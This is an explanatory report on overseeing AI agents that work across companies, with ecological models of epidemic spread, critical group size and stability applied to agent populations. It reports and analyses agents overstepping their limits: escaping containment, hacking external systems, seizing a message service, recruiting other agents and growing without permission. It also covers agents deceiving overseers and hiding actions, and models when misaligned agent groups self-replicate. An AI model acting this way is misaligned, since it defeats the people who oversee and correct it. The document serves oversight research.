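Suppose a supplier's agent offers a batch of pump parts, ready for collection on 04/03/2027. The supplier means March 4. The buyer's agent reads the date in the American style, as April 3, accepts the offer and tells a shipping agent to collect the parts that day. The shipping agent follows the instruction exactly, so the parts sit in the supplier's warehouse for 30 days at 100 euros a day, and the buyer's factory runs out of them.

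If one manufacturer owns the parts plant, the factory and the trucks, its staff can compare all three logs, find where the date changed, and pause all three agents while they correct it. Reid and colleagues' main control for this tier is a structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. A form that accepts only year-month-day dates would have prevented the mistake. A final check against the original task, such as checking whether the parts will arrive before the factory needs them, could have caught the mistake whatever its cause.

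Now suppose the three agents belong to separate firms on a trading platform. The supplier's log has March 4, the carrier's has April 3, and only the buyer's records the misreading. Once the buyer's agent has accepted, the buyer can't cancel the deal alone. Reid and colleagues propose that both agents first send a structured statement of the terms they are about to accept. Here the statements would give different dates, so the platform could block the deal. If the error still got through, a cooling-off period would give a person time to cancel, and after that the firms would have to use the platform's dispute procedure.

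A fixed form is less reliable between firms because they can give the same field different meanings. A "deadline" may be the day goods leave one company's warehouse or the day they reach the other's. The firms have to agree on definitions as well as a format.

In the open tier, the buyer's agent finds the supplier and the carrier in a public directory. The buyer has only its own log, can stop only its own agent and has no platform to settle a dispute. It can't be sure that the ambiguous date was an accident, since the supplier earns 3,000 euros in storage fees. Agents are poor at detecting bad faith. Reid and colleagues cite a test based on the party game Werewolf in which the agents playing deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

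They therefore advise companies to treat every counterparty in an open environment as potentially hostile. A company can give its agent few tools and a narrow procedure, or give it more freedom but let it deal only with agents that follow the same voluntary standards. The tools need checking too. On public servers that offer tools to agents, signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, and no review board removes a tool that secretly collects data.

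In all three tiers, the buyer can require a person to approve any binding purchase, but that person would have to see the original offer and not just the agent's interpretation of it.

Every firm in this case wants the error fixed, or at least can't openly object. Price collusion is harder to oversee because the companies that own the agents profit from it. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, in which margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no way to communicate with one another. A seller that checked only its own agent would see good results, so someone has to compare prices across sellers. Reid and colleagues give that job to the platform and want its rules to make sellers share their monitoring data.

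### Identity, delegation and shared records

To trace an action across companies, investigators need to know which agent took it and who is responsible for that agent. So each running agent needs a lasting identifier tied to an accountable owner. The technical standards for this are mature and include verifiable credentials, which are signed digital certificates that anyone can check. But no widely trusted body issues such credentials for agents. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Cancelling a credential is also difficult, because without a central provider nobody can reliably tell everyone that it is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly avoid this problem but work poorly for long-running agents.

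Payment companies have made more progress. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services around the same time. An agent that someone runs on a private computer has no equivalent of a card issuer.

If agents are not linked to their owners, one person can use many agents to pose as many independent parties, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 per person. If the buyer's agent chose suppliers by counting good reviews, a dishonest supplier could write thousands. Language models that summarise an agent's record also tend to give praise more weight than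 criticism. Reid and colleagues found no reputation system in use that solves both problems. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is still developing a registry with reputation scores.

Each time a task is delegated, the authority passed on needs to be narrower. The buyer's agent might let the shipping agent book one collection for up to 400 euros, without allowing it to change the order or hire another carrier. The agents also have to recheck their authority before each important action. In Reid and colleagues' example, a procurement agent has permission to spend $20,000 and negotiates for several days. Meanwhile, its owner realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

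Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the log of its own agents' actions and that a common log be used to make later changes detectable. A company's signature shows that it stands by the record, but the record could still be false. In the pump parts case, signed logs would establish what each agent sent and where the date changed. The contract would still have to settle who pays if a date is ambiguous. AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires companies to log agents' actions, but a joint log between companies remains mostly a proposal.

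Companies also need to hear about one another's failures. Public incident databases record harm only after it becomes public, so they miss most failures that companies find and contain internally. Reid and colleagues want federated agreements to require participants to report incidents to one another. If the supplier learned that its date format had misled one buyer, it could warn the others.

### Privacy and concentration of power

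Shared records could reveal a supplier's prices to its competitors, and permanent identities could let a platform track everything a customer's agent buys. But an agent can prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its balance. A company can also have its agents work with placeholders instead of real names, while separate software fills in the names only for recipients allowed to see them. In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

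These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which older models leaked private information about 40% of the time when summarising meetings, even when instructed to protect it. A counterparty can also learn a lot from the offers an agent refuses. One reasonable compromise would be for companies to share the terms and actions routinely but keep the agents' reasoning private unless an investigator needs it after an incident.

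The other objection is that oversight across organisations gives someone a great deal of power. A body that issues identities to agents can shut out a competitor's agents, and a platform that also keeps the records and can shut agents down can dictate terms to everyone who trades there. Open standards with several competing issuers would limit that power. Reid and colleagues describe such an arrangement, called polycentric governance, in which independent authorities operate side by side and participants voluntarily adopt common standards.

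Under this arrangement, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms, which is a serious weakness in an emergency. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wider halt. A narrow emergency power that expires quickly and leads to an outside review might address both problems, but it leaves open who would hold that power.

### What the law requires

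Laws on AI mostly place duties on the company that develops or uses a system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it, and they must remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that buys pump parts would probably fall outside the article.

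Article 14 does not mention interacting agents, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems, and Annex IV requires documentation of how a system interacts with other AI systems. A provider therefore has to consider the agents its system may interact with. But unless the whole group of agents counts as one high-risk system, the Act doesn't make anyone responsible for overseeing the group.

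These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The definition has no separate category for agents that act together. A break-in like the one in July 2026, which injured nobody, might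 not count as a critical safety incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor could examine how a developer monitors groups of its own agents. But all three state laws regulate developers, and the buyer, supplier and carrier in the pump case only use models. None of the laws would require those firms to combine their logs or appoint a common overseer.

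Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Reid and colleagues draw on it for several of their cross-company controls. One is to label data with its origin and keep the label attached as agents pass the data on. Another is for participants to jointly map which data cross organisational borders, so that each can check its own legal obligations.

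Members of the US Congress responded to the Hugging Face incident with two bills, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, and the other bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful ones. The broadcaster DW reported that the Kill Switch Act also covers incident reporting and the preservation of forensic records, but would depend on companies' cooperation. Unlike a company's internal off switch, a federal halt could in principle stop agents at several companies at once.

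### When several institutions share the work

Agents that work across companies may have many overseers, including their owners, a platform, the model's developer, auditors and regulators. These institutions have different incentives, and each knows things the others don't. For example, the supplier knows what its dates mean, and Hugging Face knew which activity on its servers was abnormal.

Overlapping institutions can duplicate work without filling the gaps between them. The incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has two entries dated August 10, 2026 that evidently overlap. *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers unauthorised hacking by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) covers hacking by agents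 from OpenAI and Anthropic during security tests. Anyone who counted entries would therefore overestimate the number of events.

Some incidents never reach an overseer. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested eight criteria for escalating an incident against ten cases, some of which involved several agents. It found that common features of such criteria systematically cause reporters to miss incidents, and that the criteria work only with supporting infrastructure. Failures that cross companies seem especially easy to miss. In the pump case, the buyer would record a late delivery, the supplier a storage bill and the carrier a normal collection, and none of these looks like an AI incident.

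Shared responsibility also makes it easier to shift blame. The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that independent testers had traced three breaches to a single testing vendor. A developer can blame the vendor's test environment, the vendor can argue that the model should not have attacked anyone, and both may be right. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand who is accountable for each system, approval and safeguard, because investigators can't always find one decisive mistake afterwards.

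### Independent investigations

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, METR called for AI companies to keep systematic records of serious misbehaviour by agents and to investigate the worst cases in depth. It said independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

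In the kind of investigation METR wants, investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. They would then look for the root cause by asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether it had emerged suddenly. They would also ask whether the company's planned fixes would address that cause.

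To answer these questions, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could learn more by training a model without some of that data and checking whether the behaviour disappeared. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one sooner.

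The case for outside oversight rests on the developer's conflict of interest. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that a laboratory can get the evidence fastest but has strong commercial and reputational reasons to settle quickly on a coherent story. This makes it badly placed to judge how serious its own incident is. However, an outside team depends on the laboratory for nearly all its evidence.

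The August inquiry at OpenAI fell well short of what METR had proposed, because the investigators could not run the research model or examine its training. Redwood Research adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and that their task did not include checking its claims.

Later reviews of Anthropic show that the terms of access affect what outside reviewers can see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers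 advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but have to rely on METR's account of what it contained.

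## What do ecological models explain about populations of agents?

A company that has safely run ten agents may want to run a thousand. Fully testing a thousand agents costs a lot, so it helps to know in advance what changes as a population grows. Ecologists and epidemiologists have studied this question for decades, and some of their equations still make sense when an agent replaces an animal or a patient. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing the risk from AI with indicators derived from theoretical ecology. They illustrate this with three indicators based on models of populations and ecosystems, and discuss the limitations of their analysis and ways to improve AI policy.

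Four ideas from these fields are directly relevant to oversight: the epidemic threshold, the Allee effect, May's stability condition, and the argument that variety protects a system against shared shocks.

### The epidemic threshold

An epidemic grows if each infected person infects, on average, more than one other person. This average is the reproduction number, $R$. If $R$ is 4, one case leads to 4 new ones, then 16, then 64. If $R$ is 0.8, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, counting the first. Among AI agents, $R$ is the average number of other agents that adopt a false claim or a forbidden plan from one affected agent.

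In a well-mixed population, where every agent is equally likely to contact every other,

$$R = c\,a\,D.$$

Here $c$ is the number of agents that an affected agent contacts per hour, $a$ is the probability that a contacted agent adopts the failure, and $D$ is the number of hours before the affected agent recovers or is stopped. An agent that contacts 10 others an hour, passes the failure to 20% of them and goes uncorrected for two hours has an $R$ of 4. If the company relied only on faster correction to stop the spread, it would have to cut those two hours to less than half an hour.

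It could instead protect some of the agents, for example with a program that checks incoming claims. If a share $v$ of the population is fully protected, each affected agent affects only $R(1-v)$ others. This is below 1 if

$$v > 1 - \frac{1}{R}.$$

With $R$ at 4, the company has to protect more than 75% of its agents to stop the failure from spreading. If it protects 70%, each failing agent still passes the failure to an average of 1.2 others, so the failure spreads. Protecting 80% lowers that average to 0.8. If the protection works only 80% of the time, the company has to give it to about 94% of the agents. If it works less than 75% of the time, giving it to every agent is not enough.

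Few systems are well mixed. An orchestrator reaches far more agents than a worker does, so protecting the orchestrator first can achieve more than these percentages suggest. Xie and colleagues' criterion for planted errors accounts for which agents are connected to which. They also warn against calculating $R$ when agents almost never drop a false claim, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

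The threshold also doesn't account for how often failures start. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, treat this as a separate quantity, like a mutation rate. In their test of 20 scenarios, agents on normal tasks took a forbidden action 0% to 5% of the time, depending on the set-up. When the researchers gave the agents the record of an unsafe plan already under way, the rate rose to between 40% and 95%. That rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers simply asked the agents to do the same harmful thing.

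An agent that rarely starts misconduct may therefore readily continue it, and a test on normal tasks would not reveal this. Suppose 40% of the agents that receive an unsafe plan adopt it. If each affected agent reaches two others, $R$ is 0.8, but if it reaches four, $R$ is 1.6. The same model can be on either side of the threshold of 1, so a developer has to estimate $R$ for each deployment. Wu and colleagues did not demonstrate a cascade, because they directly inserted unsafe records produced by a modified model and tested only how the recipient acted.

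### Links that help and links that harm

Cutting links lowers $R$, but agents also use links to correct one another. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) worked out when a network can have enough links for accuracy but few enough for safety. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own, then takes the majority answer among its own and its neighbours'. An agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

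If each link adds 0.04 to $R$, then $R$ is 0.64 with 16 links per agent and reaches 1 with 25. The network can then be both accurate and safe with 16 to 24 links per agent. If agents are twice as likely to adopt a false claim, 16 links give an $R$ of 1.28, and no network meets both requirements. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that share a model would need more neighbours or might never reach 90%.

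Adding links between agents does not always raise $R$. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, a new link weakens its existing ones and $R$ stays the same. An overseer therefore needs to know how much agents send as well as which agents they can reach.

The threshold is less sharp in a small population, where some failures spread by chance when $R$ is below 1 and most die out when it is slightly above 1. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted a cascade whenever at least seven passed on the claim. Cascades occurred in 4.6% of runs with $R$ at 0.64 and in 19.6% with $R$ at 1.2.

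Another test used six agents running on grok-4.3, a model from xAI, one of which started with a false report. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the report directly when each agent had two links, 1.33 when each had four and 1.67 when each had five. In each arrangement, a third of the agents that received the report adopted it, but the design guaranteed this. The instructions gave a reliability figure for each agent's own source, and for two of the six sources that figure was lower than the one shown for the false report. The model followed the stated figures in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore confirms that direct adoptions rise in proportion to the number of links when the adoption rate is fixed, but it does not show how gullible agents are.

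Twelve of the tasks continued until the spread stopped. With five links, the first agent convinced more than one other on average, but there was no second round because the first agent had already reached every agent that could be convinced. $R$ describes how a failure starts to spread, but the spread can stop soon afterwards if few agents in the population are susceptible.

### The Allee effect

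In the epidemic model, the number of agents is fixed. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a group of misaligned agents would keep growing if its members tried, without permission, to start more agents or recruit existing ones.

Ecological models of agent populations build on a 1932 finding by the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If animals depend on one another strongly enough, a small population dies out while a larger one of the same species grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

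Let $N$ be the number of agents in the group. They work together on an attempt to add members, which takes a time $\tau$ and succeeds with probability $p(N)$. A success adds an average of $\kappa$ new agents for each existing one, so the expected gain from an attempt is $\kappa N p(N)$. In the same time, the group loses a share $\mu$ of its members, for example because people shut them down or their computing budgets run out. Subtracting the losses and dividing by the time gives

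$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]}{\tau}.$$

The group grows if $p(N)$ is above $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if it is below. If the agents worked separately, each one's chance of success would not depend on the size of the group, so either all groups would grow or all would shrink. A critical size appears only because working together raises the chance of success.

To describe that rise, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper multiplies the work required, and they assume that each extra level solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved. If the group's useful work is proportional to its size, then

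$$p(N) = 1 - (1-p_0)\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{-g},$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate measured in a group of $N_0$ agents and $g$ is the collaboration gain. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_0\left(\frac{1-p_0}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/g}.$$

In their example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that 10% of attempts succeed. The group needs a 20% success rate to hold its size, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The critical size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. The table applies the same numbers to other group sizes, assuming that a success doubles the group before losses ($\kappa$ = 1) and that the group loses 20% of its members during each attempt.

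| Agents | Attempts that succeed | Average change per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −10.0% |
| 64 | 14.3% | −5.7% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +2.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +8.2% |

A group of 1,000 agents grows on average, even though its individual agents are no more capable than those in smaller groups. A laboratory that tested only groups of up to 64 would see every group shrink and might conclude that the model was safe in any number. It would get a warning only if it also compared success rates across group sizes.

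### How much to trust the critical size

Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy and don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. The critical size is extremely sensitive to the collaboration gain. They estimated the gain from results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a hacking benchmark, and their estimates ran from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much the agents reasoned. Across those values, with the other numbers in the example unchanged, the critical size ranges from about 90 to 1,800 agents. Each estimate of the gain comes from only three data points, and the benchmark did not test whether agents could add members.

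The result also depends on how well large groups work together. If some of the work is duplicated, the critical size in the example can rise from 463 to about 1,700. If a bottleneck limits how much useful work the group can do, the critical size may be about 550, or the group may never become capable enough to have one. If crowding makes very large groups less productive, the example group grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

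The model assumes that a large group loses members at the same rate as a small one and never runs short of resources. But large groups may be easier to detect. In July 2026, the agents at OpenAI overloaded the service that carried their messages, which led staff to discover that the agents had taken control of it. If losses rise quickly enough with group size, the population may never take off.

The equation also describes average growth, which can mislead when the whole group succeeds or fails together. At the critical size in the example, one attempt in five succeeds. A success leaves the group 80% larger after losses, and a failure leaves it 20% smaller, so one success and four failures multiply its size by 1.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.74. The average stays level only because a few lucky groups grow very large. A typical group slightly above the critical size would still shrink, while a smaller one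 might keep growing after a few early successes.

### Population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka propose that laboratories enlarge populations of agents gradually, an approach they call population pacing. A laboratory would run larger and larger groups in a controlled environment, measure how the success rate changes with size, and estimate the critical size. It would keep deployments below that size and repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because more capable agents need fewer partners. It would also measure how many agents a success could support and how quickly people shut down unauthorised ones.

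The gap in group size between testing and use is already large. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of no more than 16. A laboratory would have to extrapolate a long way from those results to predict how a group of thousands would behave. The comparison doesn't show that the larger group was dangerous, because the tasks were different.

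Pacing also takes a lot of testing. In the example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 agents raises the success rate only from 10% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a laboratory would need roughly 3,300 attempts at each size. Going straight from 16 to 64 agents reduces the number of attempts to about 900 at each size, but a bigger step is more likely to cross a threshold before anyone notices the trend. Laboratories could reduce the number of attempts by measuring partial progress instead of only success or failure.

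In the model, a group's growth depends as much on losses as on capability. People can therefore also keep a group from growing by finding and stopping unauthorised agents faster, which raises the critical size. If the share of agents lost per attempt rose from 20% to 25% in the example, the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900.

### May's stability condition

A population can also become unstable when no agent misbehaves and no new agents join on their own. Robert May's *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (1972) showed mathematically that adding species to a randomly connected system makes it less stable. In the mid-1950s, ecologists including Eugene Odum and Robert MacArthur had proposed that ecosystems with more species tend to be more stable, according to *Dissimilarity measures for generalized Lotka-Volterra systems on networks* (2026).

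May considered $S$ species in balance. Each directly affects any other with probability $C$. The effects are random, as likely to be positive as negative, and $\sigma$ is their typical strength. A species that is disturbed on its own returns to balance at a rate of 1. For a large system, the balance is stable if

$$\sigma\sqrt{SC} < 1.$$

About $SC$ other species affect each species. These effects have random signs, so they partly cancel, and their combined strength grows with the square root of their number. The condition compares this combined strength with the species' own tendency to return to balance.

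With $\sigma$ = 0.3 and $C$ = 0.1, a system of 100 species is stable because 0.3 × √10 = 0.95, which is below 1. With 200 species, the result is 0.3 × √20 = 1.34, and a small disturbance grows. The limit for stability is about 111 species.

The exact argument uses the matrix of effects between species. Any small disturbance is a mixture of patterns, each of which grows or fades at a rate given by the real part of an eigenvalue of the matrix. Allesina and Tang (2012) explain that the eigenvalues of a large random system fill a circle of radius $\sigma\sqrt{SC}$, centred on −1 when the rate of return is 1. If the radius is below 1, the whole circle lies to the left of zero, so every pattern fades.

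Suppose that 100 purchasing agents each adjust their orders after seeing the orders of about ten others. If one agent orders too much, the others react, but the disturbance dies out. The company then doubles the number of agents, and each still sees the same share of the population, now about 20 others. The same mistake can now set off growing swings in orders, even though each agent reacts to any other the same way as before.

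If the company instead let each agent see only ten others, however many joined, $SC$ would stay at 10 and the system would stay within the limit. It could also make agents react less strongly to one another or rely more on their own evidence. To estimate $\sigma$, it could slightly change one agent's order in a test and measure how much the others change theirs.

### How structure changes the limit

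May's condition applies to random connections, and real systems have structure. Two agents are enough to show why this matters. Let $a$ be the effect of the first on the second and $b$ the effect of the second on the first. The eigenvalues are then

$$-1 \pm \sqrt{ab}.$$

If each agent raises its order by 1.2 units when the other raises its order by one, the larger eigenvalue is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2, so their orders keep growing. If one agent raises its order in response to an increase by the other, while the other lowers its order in response to an increase by the first, $ab$ is negative and the square root is imaginary, so their orders go up and down in swings that fade over time.

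Predators and prey are linked in the second way, since more prey means more predators, but more predators means less prey. Allesina and Tang extended May's analysis to such relationships. For large random systems in which the two effects within a pair have correlation $r$, the condition becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{SC}\,(1+r) < 1.$$

With $r$ = −0.5, the left side falls from 1.34 to 0.67, so the unstable system of 200 species becomes stable. With $r$ = 0.5, even the system of 100 becomes unstable, at 1.42. A population is therefore less stable when its agents copy one another and more stable when they counteract each other's changes, as long as they react to current information. Corrections based on old information can make swings larger, as in Itkin's model.

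The limit is also less reliable for small systems. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* (2026) describes strongly competing species that remained stable beyond the predicted limit. Random-matrix predictions hold only for very large communities. In a moderate-sized one, stability depends on the particular feedback loops as well as the averages. A company with 15 agents would learn more by testing its system than by calculating $\sigma\sqrt{SC}$.

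A system can pass May's test and still be unsafe. For example, a group of agents that always returns to the same wrong answer after a disturbance is stable in May's sense.

### Does variety protect a population?

May later applied ecological ideas to banking with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. In *Systemic Risk in Banking Ecosystems* (2011), they argued that banks can make themselves safer in ways that make the whole system more fragile. When every bank spreads its money over the same range of investments, each is better protected, but the banks all become alike.

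In a simple example, three banks can invest in three kinds of loan. Each kind has a 10% chance of collapsing, independently of the others, and a bank fails if it loses at least two-thirds of its money. If each bank holds a different kind of loan, each has a 10% chance of failing, and all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If each bank divides its money equally among the three kinds, it fails only when at least two kinds collapse, which happens 2.8% of the time. But the banks then hold the same loans and fail together, so the chance that all three fail is 28 times as high.

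Companies choosing AI models can face the same problem. If they all pick the most reliable model, each has fewer failures, but one fault in that model can affect them all. Nagaraj and Lee analyse this in a preliminary monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views are their own.

They measure risk by the average harm in the worst 5% of cases. In their example, agents' separate mistakes cause an average harm of 0.15 per agent. In a large population these mistakes average out, so the harm per agent stays close to 0.15 even in the worst cases. If a shared fault also strikes 3% of the time and adds a harm of 1 to every agent, the average over all cases rises only to 0.18, but the average over the worst 5% rises to (3 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.15)/5 = 0.75. Adding more agents does not reduce this risk, because the fault affects all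 of them. Using different models does reduce it, because a fault in one model then affects only some of the agents.

Different models do not remove a risk that comes from agents reacting to one another. Suppose each agent adds to its own harm a fraction $\lambda$ of the average harm caused by the others. The average for the whole population is then

$$\frac{0.15}{1-\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda$ is constant, interaction raises average harm but does not make some periods much worse than others. Nagaraj and Lee suppose instead that agents follow one another more under stress, with $\lambda$ at 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in stressful ones, which occur 3% of the time. All the agents run on different models and make independent mistakes. Average harm is 0.167 in calm periods and 0.375 in stressful ones. Over the worst 5% of cases it is 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall. The agents' failures move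 together because all the agents start following one another more at the same time.

Dividing the agents into separate groups helps, but the benefit grows slowly with the number of groups. With 16 groups, the worst cases exceed the average by 0.023 instead of 0.119, and with 64 groups the excess is still 0.011. Even this reduction requires the groups to experience stress at different times, which a market-wide crisis would prevent. Designing agents not to defer more to others under pressure would address the cause directly.

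Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the rise in $\lambda$ under stress is a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models copied others less often than human finance professionals did. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Models instructed to maximise profit copied more when copying was profitable. Researchers have yet to repeat the experiment under stress, for example with short deadlines or conflicting information. If $\lambda$ did not rise under stress, different models with independent mistakes would give much better protection than this theory suggests.

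Using different models is only a partial defence against failures that spread from agent to agent. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical routes, such as a flaw in shared software, from persuasion, in which one agent agrees to another's request. Suppose each affected agent affects an average of 0.8 others by the technical route and 0.4 by persuasion. Each route alone is below the epidemic threshold of 1, but together they give an $R$ of 1.2, and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 31% of the population. Using different models weakens the technical route, because a flaw in one may not exist in another, but a persuasive request may still work on many of them.

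The two numbers should be added only if a persuaded agent can pass the failure on by both routes. If it can pass the failure on only by persuasion, the larger number determines whether the outbreak stays small, as it does in this example. In either case, isolating the agents' software and passwords does not stop persuasion. The agent that treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation in July 2026 needed a way to tell a peer's request from an instruction by someone in charge.

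Differences between agents can also cause problems. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explore a scenario in which AI agents help run an electricity grid. They identify both herding among trading agents and interactions between dissimilar agents as sources of market instability.

An overseer needs to know why agents fail together before choosing between more varied models and fewer interactions. Total failures can rise by the same amount whether agents share a weakness, spread failures to one another or tend to follow others, so the overseer can't identify the cause from the total alone. Nagaraj and Lee suggest deliberately changing which agents may contact each other, or how strongly they respond. If joint failures become less common when agents have less contact, interaction was probably causing some of them. If nothing changes, a shared weakness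 is the more likely explanation.

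## Where do ecological and evolutionary models mislead?

The epidemic threshold, the Allee effect and May's stability condition rest on assumptions that fit animals or patients better than AI agents. When agents violate one of these assumptions, the model can underestimate or overestimate the danger.

### Copies that react alike

Epidemic models usually treat each exposure as independent. Suppose each affected agent contacts four others, and the average false claim convinces 20% of the agents that receive it. Each affected agent then convinces 0.8 others on average (a reproduction number, *R*, of 0.8), so the model predicts that outbreaks die out. But copies of one model share their weights, the numbers set by training, and may all react to a claim in the same way. In the extreme case, one claim in five convinces every copy and the rest convince none. The average is still 20%, but the convincing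 claim has an *R* of 4 and reaches nearly the whole population.

Assuming that agents fail independently overstates how often a failure starts to spread and understates the worst outcome. Wu and colleagues use independence as a baseline but acknowledge that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. Real agents' failures lie somewhere between independence and perfect correlation, because agents may share prompts and models but each works from its own context.

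The standard epidemic model also assumes that people who recover are immune. A reset agent starts with a clean context but the same weights, so the same message can affect it again. A company that counted reset agents as protected would underestimate its risk.

### Agents that choose, learn and plan

The simplest epidemic models assume that contact is random. In July 2026, recruiters on the agents' message board instead sought out agents with little computing budget left. If 20% of agents would accept a proposal, ten random contacts yield two recruits on average, while ten well-chosen ones could yield ten. A model that assumes random contact therefore underestimates this kind of spread. It overestimates the spread when agents mostly contact the same few teammates, because there are soon few new agents for a failure to reach.

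Many models also hold each individual's traits fixed, so a population adapts only as better-suited individuals leave more offspring, but AI agents can pick up a technique from a message within minutes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly populations adjust to a changed environment. In its Darwinian version, individuals keep their inherited behaviour, and adjustment can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. In the agent-directed version, each individual generates several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. If learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest.

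Faster adaptation can also take a population in the wrong direction. In Lo and Zhao's model, individuals choose between two actions, and the first succeeds with probability $p$, the second otherwise. A lineage grows fastest if a share $p$ of its members choose the first action. If a share $f$ choose it instead, the expected loss in logarithmic growth per generation is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}.$$

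Suppose $p$ is 0.8, but the agents judge their variants by a faulty test that favours a share of 0.5. Once they reach that share, the loss is 0.19, so their growth factor in each generation is typically about 18% smaller than it could be. Testing more variants only gets them to the wrong target sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the mistake because it acts on real results, but it may be slow. A model with fixed traits leaves out this rapid movement towards a wrong target, so it understates the risk.

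Ecological models often assume that people have time to respond and that the links between species stay the same, and both assumptions make the risk from AI agents look smaller than it is. A wildlife manager can act on a yearly deer count, but a count of agents may be out of date before anyone reads it. Agents can also open new channels during an incident, so a stability limit calculated from earlier links may no longer apply.

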